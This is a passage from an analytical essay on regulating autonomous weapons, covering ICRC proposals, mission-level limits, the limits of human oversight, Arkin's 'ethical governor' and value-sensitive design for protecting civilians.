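Shrinking the area and the time helps less than the table suggests, because the drones also find fewer enemy vehicles. If they find a sixth as many, a commander who wants to destroy the same number must order six times as many missions, which brings the wrong attacks back to 60. Wrong attacks then fall only if the commander plans each mission with fresh information, for example about where refugees are heading. Restricting the drones to tanks or to quiet places, however, lowers the number of wrong attacks for each correct one.

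A cap on the number of attacks mainly limits the worst case. If the software mistook a new model of ambulance for an armoured vehicle, fifty drones might hit fifty ambulances before anyone noticed. If the drones had to stop after three attacks so that people could check the results, they would hit at most three. The same cap would make the drones nearly useless against a large armoured column.

None of these limits corrects the software's mistakes. When the Patriot shot down the Tornado in 2003, its software had classified the aircraft as a missile, and every army would permit missiles as targets.

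### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives a legal reason for such limits in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). People who activate an autonomous weapon don't know exactly what it will strike, or when, so the ICRC argues that they must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful. They can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

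The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how people use them, which can change after launch. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. The risk to civilians also depends on how closely a target resembles civilian objects. A weapon that recognises a type of submarine by its sonar signature is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that targets soldiers' utility trucks may hit families fleeing in similar trucks.

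The ICRC would also limit the duration, area and number of attacks, and allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time where feasible. Otherwise, the weapon would need a way to destroy or disable itself. A drone without a radio link could therefore still be legal if it targeted tanks for a short time in an area without civilians.

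The ICRC's rules would ban two kinds of weapon everywhere: those whose effects the user can't adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people, meaning weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC opposes targeting people because a person's legal status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to fire it. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and armed groups. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) raises a version of the dignity objection, that these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The ban on targeting people would not protect soldiers inside a tank, however, because the weapon's target would be the tank.

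*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) stresses that the ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. It also argues that the ICRC's restrictions mostly follow existing practice. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, mostly in places without civilians, and an operator supervises almost all of them.

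The limits could still hamper armies considerably. An air-defence battery that protects a city is surrounded by civilians, so the ICRC's rule, read literally, would forbid its automatic mode. Negotiators would need to write an exception, and could require the defenders to close the airspace before using that mode. The ban on unpredictable weapons is also hard to interpret. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among the likely examples, which could cover nearly every drone that recognises vehicles in a video. Elsewhere it is more concerned with software that keeps changing after activation, and a ban on that would restrict armies much less.

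The proposals would have forbidden the Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia for at least two reasons: propane tanks are not military by nature, and civilians were nearby. They would also have forbidden the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, in which drones reportedly attacked whatever soldiers they found. But they would not have applied to Lavender or Maven, because the ICRC's paper excludes AI decision-support systems.

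ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy paper, puts more weight on this wider use of AI than on autonomy, and asks Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement. A minimum would help only if the law specified what people must check, because an officer could otherwise meet it in 20 seconds by confirming that a target is male.

The ICRC has not yet persuaded governments to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature or to ban them from targeting people. Earlier drafts in the UN talks included the first limit, but the draft of July 2026 contained neither. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC warned states that they must act now to preserve meaningful human control.

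### Limits set mission by mission

Many officers would rather set limits for each operation, as in the mission checklist that Deveraux proposes. He also warns against reserving launch decisions for commanders more senior than necessary, because they may be slow to respond.

Flexible limits have advantages over fixed rules. A military staff can forbid attacks on a road that refugees began to use that morning, which no treaty could anticipate. It can also allow a wide search of a desert that its scouts have just checked. A fixed rule might allow attacks on tanks in both places, even if one group is parked beside a hospital.

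The people who write these limits also want the attack to succeed, so they may relax the limits when they are losing or when a target is valuable. Sources in Gaza described a permissive policy on civilian casualties, which shows how much harm flexible rules can allow.

Landmines are the ICRC's best precedent for fixed rules, since a mine that explodes when someone steps on it is a simple autonomous weapon. States agreed on restrictions in 1980, and in 1996 they added requirements such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. These requirements were much like the precautions on a mission checklist. Most states soon decided that they were not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned those mines in 1997. According to the ICRC, the number of victims has fallen greatly since then. But some military powers refuse to give up their mines before potential enemies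 do, and the armies that most want autonomous weapons might likewise stay outside a treaty.

The comparison with mines is imperfect, because a forgotten mine can kill a child decades after a war, whereas a drone's battery may last less than an hour. But Deveraux suggests that autonomous weapons could help deny ground to an enemy, as mines have long done. A drone that landed beside a road and waited for vehicles would be much more like a mine.

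States can also write numerical limits into a treaty. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from its ban if it contains fewer than ten submunitions and meets other conditions. For example, each submunition must detect and attack a single object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself.

Bell (2025), in a paper for the US Army War College, adds two more precedents: unrestricted submarine warfare and "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked people whose behaviour fitted a suspicious pattern. He finds that in such cases attackers lost some control and struggled to distinguish civilians from legitimate targets. People approved the signature strikes, but requiring a human decision did not solve the problem, because a person who attacks anyone matching a general description can make the same mistake as a machine that does so.

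Governments could combine the two approaches by agreeing on fixed outer limits and letting commanders set stricter ones for each mission. But Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes a UN debate that appears stuck on whether to have any binding treaty that prohibits certain uses.

### When an operator makes a bad system acceptable

Adding an operator can increase harm if it leads people to use a weapon they would otherwise reject. Suppose a commander would accept an error rate of at most 2% from unsupervised software, but 10% if an operator checked its proposals. At those rates, 1,000 proposals would lead to 20 wrong attacks without an operator and 40 with one, even if the operator caught 60% of the mistakes. A console that speeds up approvals can make matters worse, because the additional attacks can cancel out the benefit of checking.

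*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 documents, including laws, proposals, official guidance and manuals, on how people should oversee software that governments use outside the military. This software helps with decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial or investigate a family for child neglect. Green concludes that most research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can reliably do the checking expected of them. He also argues that the policies give a false sense of security, so agencies adopt faulty software and then blame the junior staff who use it.

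One of his examples is a Washington State law that allows some uses of facial recognition if people meaningfully review high-impact decisions. The Pentagon similarly exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, so an arms maker might avoid the review by requiring an operator to select each target, even if operators nearly always accepted the software's suggestion.

Green's evidence about people's abilities applies only partly to weapon operators. Judges and social workers often predict what someone will do, whereas weapon operators usually identify something that is already there. Soldiers can practise on cases with known answers, and in the experiments with Israeli personnel, participants tended to resist an algorithm's advice. On the other hand, a social worker may have days to check a recommendation and no enemy trying to deceive the software. Families can also appeal against a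 wrong decision about benefits, which they can't do after an airstrike.

His argument about incentives carries over better, because armed forces can also cite an operator's presence when they defend a weapon. Requiring an officer to approve each name that Lavender chose may have made the system's reported error rate easier to accept. This is an inference, since there is no public evidence of what the army would have done without that requirement.

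Green wants government agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He would not abandon human oversight or ban all government algorithms. Armed forces would resist publishing a weapon's weaknesses, but they could show its error rates and catch rates to legislators in a closed session. A weapon would then qualify for exemption from review through its test results, not merely by having a console.

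### What would armies use instead?

A ban may do harm if it leads commanders to use less precise weapons. Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that bans and excessive regulation are counterproductive. He thinks experienced operators with well-controlled autonomous weapons could comply with the law and use force more ethically.

His argument depends on how often commanders would replace the banned attacks with other attacks. Suppose a drone attack on a missile launcher kills one bystander on average and an artillery barrage kills four. If a treaty bans the drone, more bystanders die if commanders shell more than a quarter of the launchers that the drones would have attacked, and fewer die if they shell less than a quarter. Commanders would not shell launchers that are out of artillery range or too close to houses to risk a barrage.

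The ICRC replies that people who promote new weapons often promise greater precision, but the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a good reason to distrust the promises, but it doesn't show that the same wars would have killed fewer people with older weapons, because the armies might have attacked the same places less accurately.

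The ICRC's proposal would cause less of this problem than a complete ban, since armies could still use autonomous weapons against tanks and radars. The problem is greatest with the ban on targeting people, because an army facing infantry under heavy jamming might turn to artillery. That would be safer for bystanders only if commanders used artillery much less often than they would have used autonomous weapons.

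### Could a machine outperform a stressed soldier?

In the late 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building the constraints into the machine. He designed software called an "ethical governor" that sits between the system that plans an attack and the weapon that carries it out. Engineers would encode the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement in the governor, and it would block any attack that broke a prohibition or that the mission's orders did not call for.

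Arkin expected machines to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot has no fear for its life, so it can wait for more information before shooting, and it feels no anger after a comrade's death. He also thought it could avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that Navy specialists suspected aboard the Vincennes.

Humans also make targeting mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

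Ramos thinks that AI that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. That depends on the information available, since a machine that used only the same intercepts and sightings might have reached the same conclusion as the platoon. A simple rule that blocked fire near any Ranger's known position could have helped more, if the positions were accurate. This would be a more modest use of Arkin's idea, because the machine could only block attacks by humans, not start its own.

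Ramos would still have people decide whether to kill in close ground combat. A child by a roadside could be hiding, playing or planting a bomb, and he argues that a machine only compares patterns, whereas a soldier considers context and intent. He may be right about current weapons, but a claim about what AI can never do is hard to defend. He is also too confident that it is straightforward to tell objects apart in "low-clutter" environments such as structured airspace, where he accepts that autonomous weapons may work. The crews that shot down Flight 655, the Tornado and Flight 752 all misidentified aircraft in flight.

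One soldier's account can't establish how often people make such mistakes, but it shows that even elite troops with several apparently independent sources of information can make them. Drone pilots make mistakes too, despite being far from the battlefield. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, attribute some of these errors to fatigue, distress and mental overload, which don't affect AI. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that giving a machine a role that had relied on human judgement morally changes war, even if the machine doesn't decide as a person would. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether people or machines would kill fewer civilians.

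The evidence since Arkin's proposal doesn't settle the matter either. No army seems to have published a trial in which soldiers and an autonomous weapon were tested on the same difficult cases involving civilians. The drones near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia are poor tests because no account suggests they had anything like his governor, though they do show that armies may field weapons without one.

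His constraints also vary in difficulty. A drone with reliable navigation can stay within a boundary or avoid a list of protected buildings. A rule such as "don't attack anyone who is surrendering" is much harder to follow, because the drone must first recognise the surrender. The governor can only apply the rule to the information it gets from the sensors and software.

Calmness doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide involved systematic, organised violence. Those campaigns were so destructive largely because their leaders chose to attack civilians. Arkin's machine would be safer than an angry soldier only if its orders were lawful. A soldier might refuse unlawful orders, but a machine would need a constraint that its owners couldn't switch off.

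### Designing with civilians in mind

Civilians near a target have at least as much at stake in a weapon's design as its operator. Engineers can take these civilians into account through value-sensitive design, a method that Umbrello applies to autonomous weapons. They first study where and how people will use a system, then identify the values it affects and turn them into design requirements. They test prototypes and keep monitoring the system in use, since software that learns may stop behaving according to the values its designers built in.

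For the drones in the earlier example, the value might be civilians' safety while fleeing. The requirement might be not to attack wheeled vehicles on evacuation routes, and testers could check this by driving overloaded family cars past a prototype. Umbrello distinguishes values that a design should promote from those it must respect. An army might want to promote the defence of its troops while respecting civilian life, but engineers can't determine from this distinction how much danger the troops should accept to spare a car that might be carrying a bomb.

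*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), from the EU's European Defence Agency, includes a similar exercise with a fictional drone operator. She is defending a position against armoured personnel carriers. Another operator has just lost the connection to a drone during its final approach, so she switches on her own drone's autonomous mode and confirms one carrier as its target. The video cuts out several hundred metres from the target, and the drone finishes the attack alone. Under the American definition, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon because she chose the target.

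In the scenario, nobody can abort the attack once the link has failed, so people have to set the rules beforehand. The software can't tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones because both sides use similar equipment. The agency suggests such a drone could attack only infrastructure and hold fire whenever it detects human life. That might protect someone walking past a bridge, but a drone with these limits would be of little use against the carriers. It wouldn't attack if it detected the soldiers inside, and a drone that couldn't detect them might also miss a family inside a building.

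The agency lists civilians around the target, the environment and future generations as stakeholders, but its analysis of the effects focuses on the operator, her team and various institutions. It considers the support the operator would need as a "second victim" if her actions had devastating consequences, and gives much less attention to the people the drone might hit.

Designers can consult survivors of earlier attacks in place of future victims, along with doctors and aid workers who know how civilians move during a war. These people might want different features than an operator would, such as current maps of shelters and hospitals for the weapon to use, or a way for a hospital to report that it has moved. An army would have to guard against false reports, since an enemy could use them to protect its own vehicles. The army could also ask the same people to suggest test cases, such as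 ambulances without markings, and then count how often the weapon wrongly attacks in those tests.
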